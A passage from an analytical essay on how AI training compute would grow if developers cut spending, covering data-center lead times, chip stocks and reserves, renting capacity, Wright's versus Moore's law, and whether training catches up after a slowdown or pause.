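Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They estimated that this stock was growing 2.2x a year, so it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035, because the delays accumulate from one step to the next. That works out to average growth of about 1.5x a year over the ten years, so longer lead times would lower the growth rate even if no one cut a budget.

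They are confident about the direction of this effect but much less confident about its size, which they think could be half their estimate. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent. They mostly add a year for each tenfold increase, but one passage implies eight months. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if better tests let them predict earlier what a model will earn. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction.

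xAI built Colossus in 122 days, which is the best evidence that a determined company can beat the typical time of about two years for such a project. By contrast, Meta expects its Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. The two cases show how widely construction times vary, though neither is a good guide to the average.

OpenAI's spending has so far grown faster than even the trend without delays. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The trend without delays, 2.2x a year, would have raised spending from $13 billion in mid-2025 to about $29 billion. This suggests that investors are not yet waiting for returns, but it doesn't refute Edelman and Ho, who expect the delays to get worse as the machines get larger.

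Other companies also commit to the next expansion before the last one has paid off. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would be surprised to have less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Musk said power, cooling and electrical equipment were the obstacles to going faster, and did not mention needing to see revenue first. Lead times would limit growth in the way Edelman and Ho describe only if investors became more cautious and started waiting for one expansion to pay off before funding the next.

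### Deliveries after a cut

Suppose a developer stops approving new projects in January 2027 and starts again two years later. The chips it has already ordered keep arriving until about the middle of 2027 and, if Epoch AI's assumption about installation is right, go into use one or two quarters after the supplier sells them. Very large sites it approved in 2025 and 2026 open between 2027 and 2029. The developer could therefore still begin its largest training run so far in 2028. The run takes months, so the public might not see the resulting model until 2029.

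By then the developer is spending again, but the first very large site it approves in January 2029 does not open until 2031. New machines are scarcest around 2030, after the budget has recovered. Someone tracking only spending would think the slowdown was over when it had not yet affected training.

If lead times stay the same, a two-year gap in approvals later causes a two-year gap in openings. The gap in openings will be longer if the developer loses its place in the queue for a grid connection or for memory chips. It can be much shorter if the developer stops buying chips but keeps building, because a restart with an empty data center and a power supply ready takes about half a year plus installation, instead of two to three years.

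Contracts also keep new capacity arriving. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, told the US securities regulator that it had about $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An earlier confidential prospectus put the total at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. About 80 percent of that earlier total could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A developer with such contracts saves nothing by refusing delivery. But the contracts protect the supplier only while the customer can pay, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

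### What the existing stock does

When a company buys fewer new chips, the ones it already owns keep working. If a company has 100 units of computing power and bought 60 of them in the last year, its stock grew from 40 to 100, or 2.5x. The world's computing capacity grew by a similar factor, 2.6x, in the year to November 2026, so about 62 percent of it was less than a year old.

In the first two rows of the table, the company buys the same number of units each year, either 60 or 30. In the last two, it spends the same amount each year instead, and we assume that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. All entries are calculated on the assumption that the company retires no chips.

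| Purchases after the last year of growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units a year | 160 | 220 | 280 | 1.6x | 1.27x |
| 30 units a year | 130 | 160 | 190 | 1.3x | 1.19x |
| Same spending, better chips | 178 | 279 | 411 | 1.78x | 1.47x |
| Half the spending, better chips | 139 | 190 | 256 | 1.39x | 1.35x |

If the company halves its purchases, its stock still almost doubles in three years, but annual growth falls immediately from 2.5x to 1.3x. Growth slows more gradually if purchases stay at 60 units a year, because those units are a smaller share of the stock each year.

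Leaving out retirements makes little difference at first. If chips last six years, those due for retirement in the first year were bought when the stock was less than half a percent of its present size. Retirements matter much more once the large numbers of chips bought in recent years reach that age.

A developer's stock of chips matters for training if the developer can use old and new chips together. The earlier flat-budget calculation assumed that the largest run takes place on a single new machine, whose speed grows only 1.3x a year. With the same flat budget, a company's whole stock grows 1.78x in the first year and 1.47x in the third. If a developer's runs use a steady share of its whole stock, growth in their training compute would therefore slow gradually.

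### The tenfold reserve

Developers have not needed the full capacity of their largest machines to train a single model. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the leading company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. They calculated the required speed by dividing each run's training compute by its length and assuming 40 percent utilisation, so the time chips spend waiting for data does not fully explain the gap.

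A tenfold reserve would sustain growth of 4x a year for 1.7 years, even if the machines stopped growing altogether. With a flat budget, the remaining sources of growth supply 2x a year as long as number formats and run length keep contributing. A developer that wants 4x would then use up a factor of 2 of the reserve each year, so it would last 3.3 years. If those two sources have run out and only cheaper computing is left, the reserve would last two years. All three durations are calculated from the growth rates.

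No developer could use the whole reserve. Pilz and colleagues did not count the experiments that come before a final training run, and the company with the largest machine is not always the one training the largest model. If developers could use only a factor of three, the 3.3 years would shrink to 1.6 and the two years to one.

The reserve may also have become smaller since then. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a 90-day run on all of Colossus would have used about 6 × 10²⁶. If xAI trained Grok 4 there in 90 days, it used about 80 percent of the machine's capacity and had room for only a slightly larger model in the same time. A longer run or lower-precision number formats would leave more room.

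In late 2026, the largest training runs again have more room to grow on existing supercomputers, at least in principle. The roughly 100,000 chips used to train GPT-6 Astra are about as fast as 250,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 is six times as fast as that (arithmetic). But Colossus 2 belongs to a competitor, so OpenAI would have to rent it.

### Moving chips from other work

The quickest way to enlarge a training run is to reassign chips from other uses. Edelman and Ho think developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years this way, even if longer lead times slowed the growth of their total chip stock.

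At the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 850,000, served research and training. Using all of these for one run would give it more than three times the computing power used for Astra, equal to about 11 months of growth at 4x a year (arithmetic). It would also stop all of the company's experiments until the run ended. Developers use experiments to find better training methods and to check them before an expensive run, so the largest model might be trained with an outdated method, and the next one would start late.

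A company that moves chips from inference to training loses revenue. Suppose OpenAI moved a fifth of the chips that run its products to research and training. Research and training would then have 20 percent more chips, equal to less than two months of growth at the trend rate (own calculation). OpenAI would also have to turn away customers or offer them slower service.

The loss of revenue could be substantial. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That is about $1.80 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. Some of the compute went into research and training, so the part that served customers must have earned more than $1.80 per dollar. A developer that has cut its budget because money is short can hardly afford to give up that income.

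Developers also don't always give priority to their largest training run. When OpenAI was short of chips in 2025, it trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor and kept serving users. A company under pressure might do the same, and lower spending would then reach its training runs sooner than we would expect from the reserve.

### Renting from other companies

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other services. A developer that stops building supercomputers can try to rent some of these chips.

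In the largest such deal, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 (the original Colossus) and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Anthropic therefore expected to have more than 220,000 chips within about two months, whereas building a data center for that many normally takes one to two years.

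That was possible only because SpaceX had spare chips. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that Colossus ran at less than half its capacity in 2025. SpaceX and Anthropic have since enlarged the deal, which will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026. Google, which owns more AI chips than any other company, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October.

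Getting compute quickly is expensive. The original contract comes to $15 billion a year, about twice what Pilz and colleagues estimated for the hardware of Colossus in March 2025. This comparison overstates the premium, because the rent also covers electricity, operation and part of a second site, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The hourly price of renting chips rose about 30 percent across the industry in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

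A developer that rents a supercomputer can also lose access to it. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, the agreements can't be cancelled before January and March 2027 respectively, but after that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that the earliest possible exit has moved from November 2026 to April 2027. A training run can last longer than 90 days, so a developer that relies on such a contract might have to interrupt its largest run or move it elsewhere. The same clause lets Anthropic cut its spending much faster than if it owned the building. If it left, the chips would remain in Memphis, where another developer could rent them.

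Spare capacity can disappear within months. In May 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that Meta could sell computing services if it found it had overbuilt. Bloomberg then reported that Meta was developing such a business (Hindustan Times, *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*). In September Meta started selling AI services to other companies, but it had no specific plans to lease out data centers (Engadget, *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*).

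By December Meta was looking for chips itself. tradingcenter.it's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was negotiating to rent about 375 megawatts from the cloud company Crux AI, three quarters of what Crux plans to open in 2027, and more chips from Google. Neither contract is signed. A developer that had counted in July on using Meta's spare machines would now be competing with Meta to rent from other companies.

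Renting moves chips between companies but adds none to the world's total. To illustrate how long companies can grow faster than that total, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. They would reach that point much sooner if total purchases stopped growing.

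### Joining several sites

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this more often, because a single site may not be able to get enough power. Spreading a run would also let a company with a flat budget combine this year's machine with those it bought earlier.

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and signals take longer to travel between distant sites than within one building. Utilisation falls while the chips wait. If a developer joins two equal machines and utilisation drops from 40 to 30 percent, the pair does 1.5 times as much work as one machine. At a growth rate of 4x a year, that equals three and a half months of growth, compared with six months if utilisation had stayed at 40 percent. If utilisation drops to 20 percent, the pair does no more work than one machine.

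SpaceX had problems with signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Chips of different generations work at different speeds, so if each gets the same amount of work, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones finish. This is a particular problem for a company that has stopped buying chips, since its reserve consists of older machines.

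Joining sites may still be practical despite one failed attempt. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster because it was too large for a single one. But a developer can't count every chip it owns as part of its reserve, and the SpaceX case suggests that some companies would rather rent out an old machine than try to connect it to a new one.

### One company's retreat and a shock to all

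The frontier is the largest training run at any company. It stops growing only if the leader stops increasing the size of its runs and no other company overtakes it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Suppose OpenAI had stopped training then and Anthropic had been the next largest. If both companies used the same share of their chips for their largest run, the frontier would have fallen by a factor of at most 1.7, which is less than five months of growth at 4x a year. If Google DeepMind had as many chips as OpenAI, which is possible, the frontier might not have fallen at all.

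When one company retreats, leading developers can gain computing power. In August 2026, Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of SpaceX engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to the New York Times report. SpaceX still trains its own models, but it has given up a large part of its computing power, on machines that had been partly idle, to Anthropic and Google.

None of this helps if every company cuts back for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If their reasons are unrelated, all five stop in the same year only about once in 3,000 years. If they all depend on the same lenders, and those lenders have a 20 percent chance of withdrawing each year, all five stop together about once in five years.

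Spending at the leading companies does depend on many of the same factors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it. One customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the share of SpaceX's revenue from renting to Anthropic and Google at more than half. If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, SpaceX would lose much of the money it needs for its next data center, and Amazon and Google would lose a customer and part of an investment.

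Investors already treat news about one company as news about the whole industry. When Bloomberg reported in July that Meta might rent out computing power, an index of chip companies' shares fell 11 percent in two days. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron lost 17 and 15 percent. Meta had not cut its spending, and most analysts doubted that it would. An actual cut by one of the largest buyers could make financing more expensive for the others, even if their own businesses were doing well.

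The cause of such a shock determines how much of the reserve remains. If money is short everywhere, companies in difficulty may rent out their installed chips cheaply, and a developer with enough cash could train a record model during the slump. If memory or electricity is short, every developer wants more chips than it can get, and few have any to rent out. The size of the largest training runs would then depend on how much computing power each company could free from its own experiments and products.

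## Would chips improve as fast if the largest buyers cut back?

A company with a flat budget can still train a larger model each year if chip performance per dollar keeps rising. The calculations so far assume that it grows by 1.3x a year, however little companies buy. That is reasonable if chip makers mainly need time to design better chips. But if chips improve because chip makers make and sell more of them, lower spending slows the growth of training compute both because companies buy less hardware and because the hardware improves more slowly.

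### Two laws that usually agree

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In the general form that Farmer and Lafond use for their random-walk forecasts, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = c₀ × e^(−μt)

Here t is the time in years and μ sets the speed of the decline. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright, who studied airplane manufacturing in 1936. It makes cost depend on cumulative production Q, the number of units ever made:

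cost = c₁ × Q^(−w)

Each doubling of Q lowers the cost by the same percentage. If the exponent w is 0.33, a doubling lowers it by about 20 percent, which is what Wright found for airplanes.

Suppose that cumulative production grows by a steady factor G every year. Under Wright's law, the cost then falls by a factor of G^w every year. Since G and w are both constant, the cost also follows Moore's law, with μ = w × ln G. Data from such a period cannot be used to tell which law is correct, because both fit equally well and predict the same future costs.

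Moore's law and Wright's law lead to different forecasts if chip production slows. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative production doubles every year while price-performance rises 1.3x. Under Wright's law, price-performance is proportional to cumulative production raised to a power w, so 2^w = 1.3 and w is about 0.38. If the growth of cumulative production then fell to 1.3x a year, price-performance would still rise 1.3x a year under Moore's law, but only 1.3^0.38, or about 1.1x, under Wright's. After five years of slower growth, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much speed as at the start under Moore's law and 1.6 times as much under Wright's.

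The result depends little on the assumed doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production instead grows 2.6x a year, as the world's AI computing capacity does, w is only 0.27, and the same slump would reduce the yearly gain to 1.07x.

Under Wright's law, chip progress depends on cumulative production, which never falls, so progress would slow gradually. With a flat budget, growth in the total computing power ever bought would approach 1.3x a year only after several years. The same budget would then buy less computing power than it would have with faster progress, which would slow cumulative production further.

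Under Wright's law, a one-time cut would also lower training compute by more than the cut itself. If annual chip production dropped to half its old path and then resumed doubling every year, cumulative production would eventually be half its old path too. Price-performance would end up 1.3x lower than it would have been, a delay of about one year. Training compute would therefore end up 2.6-fold below its old trend (2 × 1.3) instead of 2-fold. It would still return to its old growth rate, whereas a lasting fall in the growth of production would permanently lower the growth rate of price-performance.

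### Forecasts for 51 technologies

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had studied, again by forecasting from past dates. Its Wright's law forecasts used actual production figures from after those dates, which a real forecaster would not have known.

Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law looked somewhat better at the longest horizons, but there are few forecasts that far ahead. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared six laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first, though Farmer and Lafond describe that result as roughly a tie with Moore's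 law.

The near-tie doesn't mean that production is unimportant. Output of most of these products grew exponentially, and adding up past output smooths out the bad years. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this smoothing:

variance of growth in Q ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g / 2)

where g is the average growth rate of production on a logarithmic scale. If production grows about 10 percent a year, yearly growth in Q fluctuates only about a fifth as much as growth in production. If production doubles every year, it fluctuates nearly three fifths as much (arithmetic). A slump in AI chips would therefore be a better test of the two laws than most of the past data.

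The same study gives exponents of 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, compared with 0.38 for solar modules. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds an exponent of 0.34. These exponents describe how cost and production moved together. Because cheaper products also sell better, the higher exponents for chips don't establish that chips depend unusually heavily on production.

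### American production in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how fitting Wright's law can exaggerate the effect of production on costs. Suppose computing gets 1.3x cheaper every year regardless of how much is produced. If purchases rise by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, the falling price makes them grow 1.3x a year. If other demand multiplies purchases by a further 1.54x a year, production doubles every year. Fitting Wright's law to these data would give an exponent of 0.38, the same as in the earlier example, even though production has no effect on costs (arithmetic).

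Measuring the true effect of production on cost requires production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in World War II came close to meeting this condition. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces based their orders more on what they needed at the front than on cost. Production later levelled off and fell, so cumulative production did not grow at a steady rate.

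Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that progress can continue when output drops, though Wright's law also predicts the falling labor, since every additional car adds to experience.

The three researchers estimated

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log Q + error

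where a is the decline that comes with time and b is the effect of experience. They applied this to three sets of data. The table gives their estimates of the share that comes with time, and the remainder is the share they credit to experience.

| Data | Coverage | Cost decline per month | Due to time | Due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
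| Unit cost | 523 military products, each at two dates | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | Branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

Both the earlier version and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), conclude that time and experience contributed about equally. The labor data give the most robust results. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide. The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers are assumed to have had before the war. Under other plausible assumptions, the share due to time rises to as much as 70 percent.

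Other studies of wartime production differ on the effect of experience. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, which Lafond and colleagues did not find in their broader data. A study of cargo ships attributed most of the gain in labor productivity to better equipment, which shipyards acquired while they were gaining experience.

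Much of the progress in AI chips comes from new designs, whereas wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed ones. The wartime estimates also leave out research spending, because there were no monthly data on it by product. The decline attributed to time may therefore include the effects of research that governments would not have paid for in peacetime. An even split is a reasonable middle assumption for chips, but the wartime evidence supports it only loosely.

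The next table applies that split to the slump in the first example, in which growth in cumulative production falls from 2x to 1.3x a year. The last column assumes that the budget for the largest machine stays flat and that shorter number formats and longer runs keep contributing. All entries are calculated.

| What lowers the cost of chips | Price-performance per year | Price-performance over five years | Training compute per year |
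|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (Moore's law) | 1.3x | 3.7x | 2.0x |
| Time and experience equally | 1.2x | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| Experience only (Wright's law) | 1.1x | 1.6x | 1.7x |

If the even split is replaced with the lowest wartime share for experience, price-performance grows 1.22x a year. With the highest share, it grows 1.17x. A flat budget directly reduces the growth of training compute from 4x to 2x, a much larger effect than any further loss from slower chip progress. That further loss would matter more once number formats and run length stopped contributing to growth.

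### Does chip progress depend on AI companies?

People debated this question in 2024 when discussing a proposed pause on large training runs. Opponents of a pause warned of an overhang, in which chips keep improving while training stands still and developers then make a sudden jump. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, so chip makers would spend less on research and new factories. It cites the chip shortage of the time as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom and might be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying.

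One commenter estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. The estimate assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last. The factor of four comes from a comparison of two gaming cards. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.3x a year, it would grow about 2.2x in three years. Even if a pause had no effect on chip makers, the jump from better hardware would be far smaller than the commenter feared.

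Commenters' more serious objections were that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that customers would still need chips to run existing models, and that research already under way would continue for several years. Some commenters also thought that expertise and factory capacity limited chip progress more than demand did.

Nvidia's latest results largely refute the argument about games. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centers, or about 93 percent. If data center sales halved, the rest of its business would have to grow to more than seven times its current size to make up the lost revenue.

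The argument about existing models is harder to dismiss, because data center revenue includes sales of chips used to serve users. A pause in training would leave that demand in place, but a company short of money would buy fewer chips for both training and serving. The post's argument is therefore stronger for a fall in spending than for the training pause it discusses.

Hyperscalers, the largest buyers, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52 percent, of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If they halved their purchases and nobody else did, quarterly revenue would fall to about $86 billion, still 50 percent more than a year earlier (arithmetic), and cumulative production would keep growing quickly. Assuming that only hyperscalers would cut back is optimistic, however, because many of the smaller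 cloud companies depend on the same lenders and AI developers.

Nvidia could also afford to continue its research for some time. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, compared with about $87 billion left from sales after production costs. But it has committed to buying $390 billion worth of supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, or an average of $51 billion a quarter. Those purchases plus operating expenses at their present level would equal slightly more than half of current revenue (arithmetic), so if sales halved, Nvidia's surplus cash from sales could quickly disappear.

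The commitments also mean that suppliers will have orders to fill in 2027 even if Nvidia's customers cut back. The commenters were probably right that chip progress would continue through the first year or two of a slump. But if chip makers expected several years of weak sales, they would have less reason to develop expensive new designs or build factories for them, even if they could afford to. According to a study that Lafond and colleagues cite, chemical companies with more production experience expected to produce more in future, which gave them more reason to invest in research. This supports the post's author's argument about a long slump, but not about a short one.

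### Cheaper chips during a slump

A fall in demand may also lower prices. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, so equipment that sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If the margin fell to 60 percent and production costs stayed the same, that equipment would sell for $63. Each dollar would then buy 1.6 times as much computing power, equal to almost two years of progress at 1.3x per year. At a margin of 50 percent, each dollar would buy about twice as much. Chips from other companies and the parts of a data center that Nvidia doesn't sell might not get cheaper by the same amount.

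A chipmaker's margin can fall because production costs rise, not only because it cuts prices for buyers. Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, even though it expects revenue to rise to $130 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Memory prices could also fall sharply if demand weakens, because present shortages leave room for a large drop. In the 51-technology data from Lafond and colleagues, the cost of DRAM fell by about 36 percent in a typical year. The fall would be only 6 percent in a year one standard deviation above the trend, and 56 percent in a year one standard deviation below it (arithmetic). Chip makers may have to wait for the benefit, though, because Nvidia has signed memory contracts that run for several years. According to Tom's Hardware, these contracts account for most of the latest increase in Nvidia's commitments.

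Companies in trouble may also sell the chips they already own. At the usual rate of progress, a new chip offers 1.69 times as much speed per dollar as one bought two years earlier, so a used chip of that age is the better buy if its price has fallen by more than 41 percent, ignoring its higher electricity use. But each used chip bought instead of a new one reduces the manufacturer's sales and, if Wright's law holds, slows its future progress.

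Lower prices could outweigh slower progress for several years. Suppose prices fall enough at the start of a slump for each dollar to buy 1.6 times as much computing power, and the yearly gain in price-performance falls from 1.3x to 1.2x. A dollar would buy more computing power than it would have without the slump for nearly six years. If the yearly gain fell to 1.1x, the advantage would last just under three. Both estimates assume that prices stay low. If demand recovered after three years and Nvidia restored its old margin, a dollar would then buy about a fifth less computing power than it would have without the slump, even with yearly gains of 1.2x (arithmetic).

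## After a slowdown, would training compute catch up with its old trend?

The usual reason to expect a rebound is the overhang argument from the debate about a training pause. If a government limits the size of training runs while chips keep improving, training compute could return to its old trend very quickly, or even in a jump, once it lifts the limit. People who worry about AI safety take this possibility seriously because a jump would give researchers and the public less time to adjust than steady growth would.

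Training compute would probably catch up only partway with its old trend. It would catch up fully if chips, money and knowledge together set an underlying curve, and developers returned to it as soon as nothing held them back. At the other extreme, growth would resume at its old rate from wherever it stopped, so compute would stay below the old trend (a level shift). The outcome is probably in between partly because developers learn from each training run. A company that has already trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP is likely to manage 10²⁸ better than one that skipped that step.

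### What two lost years would cost

Suppose the largest training run stays the same size for two years. At 4x a year, the old trend would by then have reached a run 16 times as large. Better chips supply a factor of 1.3² of that, or about 1.7, for the same money. The developer has to pay for the rest:

16 / 1.7 ≈ 9

The budget for the training machine would have to jump about ninefold. If runs can also lengthen at their past rate of 1.4x a year, two years of longer runs supply another factor of about 2:

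16 / (1.7 × 2) ≈ 5

A fivefold jump is then enough (arithmetic). Nesov estimates that the computing hardware at Abilene costs about $27 billion. If the developer started from a machine of that price, it would need to spend roughly $130 billion to $260 billion on the next one. The upper figure is more than Amazon plans to invest in all of 2026.

Returning to the old trend more slowly is easier to finance each year but takes more money in the end, because the trend keeps rising. To catch up three years after the standstill, the developer needs a training run 1,024 times as large as its last one. If changes in number formats and longer runs keep contributing, its budget has to grow about 32-fold over that time, or 3.2x a year. If only chips improve, the budget has to grow 6.5x a year (own calculation). OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026, so growth of about 3.2x in a single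 year has a precedent.

Even in the easier case, the machine needed to rejoin the old trend at the end of the three years would cost about $860 billion, as much as it would have cost without the standstill. A company that stopped because it could not afford to keep up with the trend could hardly afford to catch up with it, unless its revenue had grown a great deal in the meantime.

### Chips that someone has already installed

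These calculations assume that the developer has to buy the whole machine. After a limit on training, the developer may already own most of the chips because it kept buying them to serve customers, but it won't already own them if the slowdown came from a fall in investment.

The next table uses the same company as before, whose stock of chips grew 2.5x in the last year before the slowdown. It shows how much the stock grows in two years and how far that falls short of the 16-fold increase, assuming the largest run uses a constant share of the stock. All entries are calculated.

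| During the two years | Growth of the chip stock | Still missing | Still missing if runs also lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is limited, purchases keep growing | 6.3x | 2.6x | 1.3x |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 2.8x | 5.7x | 2.9x |
| Spending on chips halves | 1.9x | 8.4x | 4.3x |
| The company buys no chips | 1x | 16x | 8.2x |

In the first row, the developer could make up the 1.3x shortfall within months by moving chips from other work. In the other rows, it has to order machines, and the old trend would move further ahead while the developer waited for large sites to open.

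The first row is the case the overhang argument describes, and it may be too favourable to a rebound. Developers would have put the new chips to work for paying customers, who would object to losing them. A long limit on training would also make new chips less attractive to buy, so purchases might not keep growing. Still, the ranking of the rows doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a limit on training leaves hardware available for a rebound, while a slump in spending mostly leaves a smaller stock of chips than there would have been.

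Companies that had put off buying chips while they waited for power or memory would still have the money to buy them later, but companies that had lost their funding would not.

### Precedents in other technologies

If technologies usually returned to their old trend after an interruption, there should be historical examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for them in two databases, which together contain several hundred graphs. One is AI Impacts' own collection of 21 case studies of technological progress. The other is the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them recording a technology's average cost and production over time.

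To count as a case, a graph had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend line. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation. The later growth had to come from an important input that had kept improving during the pause. For vehicles, that input might be engines.

Nothing met all these conditions, but the land speed record came closest. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes. Nobody broke it again until 1947, and it did not rise significantly until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stopped just short of the trend line fitted to 1920 to 1940.

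Fibre-optic cables look more like a full catch-up, since their capacity stalled and then returned to its earlier trend. AI Impacts excludes them because the delay came from the technology itself, not from an outside event that kept engineers from using something they already had. Most new generations of cable needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators improved in similar bursts, which came from new designs.

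AI Impacts also considered American Prohibition, a ban on alcohol that the government completely reversed. Brewing and distilling continued abroad from 1920 to 1933 and American industry improved, so alcohol production might have become much cheaper by the time the ban ended. No usable cost figures exist to check this, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

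This is fairly weak evidence against catch-up in AI. The search counted matches, but not the total number of pauses with an outside cause in the graphs. If there were only a handful of such pauses, finding only one partial match is unsurprising. The land speed record is also a poor guide because so little money was involved, with the most expensive cars costing tens of millions of dollars at most. With more money, the sport might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

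The explanations that AI Impacts offers are more informative than the count. One is that governments seldom lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the suspension with strict guidelines. This explanation applies to limits on training but not to a slump in investment. Two others apply to both. Investors and skilled people leave a field that has disappointed them, and the people take longer to return than the money. An input also improves more slowly when its main customer stops buying. Cars built to set speed records were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is most of the market for Nvidia's chips.

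A reader of the post objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains a large model. This difference would produce some catch-up. But chips that improve 1.3x a year would close only about a fifth of the gap left by two lost years, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a slump also lowered prices enough for each dollar to buy another 1.6 times as much compute, cheaper computing would close a little over a third of the gap (arithmetic), and higher spending would have to close the rest.

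### The Top500 after 2013

The Top500 list provides a longer test of whether computing returns to an old trend. It has recorded the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. In June 2013, after the total had risen 81 percent in one year, The Register's *Top500* (2013) calculated that it would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in about two years. Growth slowed almost at once. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) noted a "noticeable slowdown" a year later, and slides from TOP500 (2018) mark June 2013 as a break in the trend.

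The table extends the average growth rate from June 1993 to June 2013, 1.84x a year, and compares the result with later lists. The figure for 2024 comes from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and those for 2026 come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The growth rates and shortfalls are calculated from these figures and the earlier lists.

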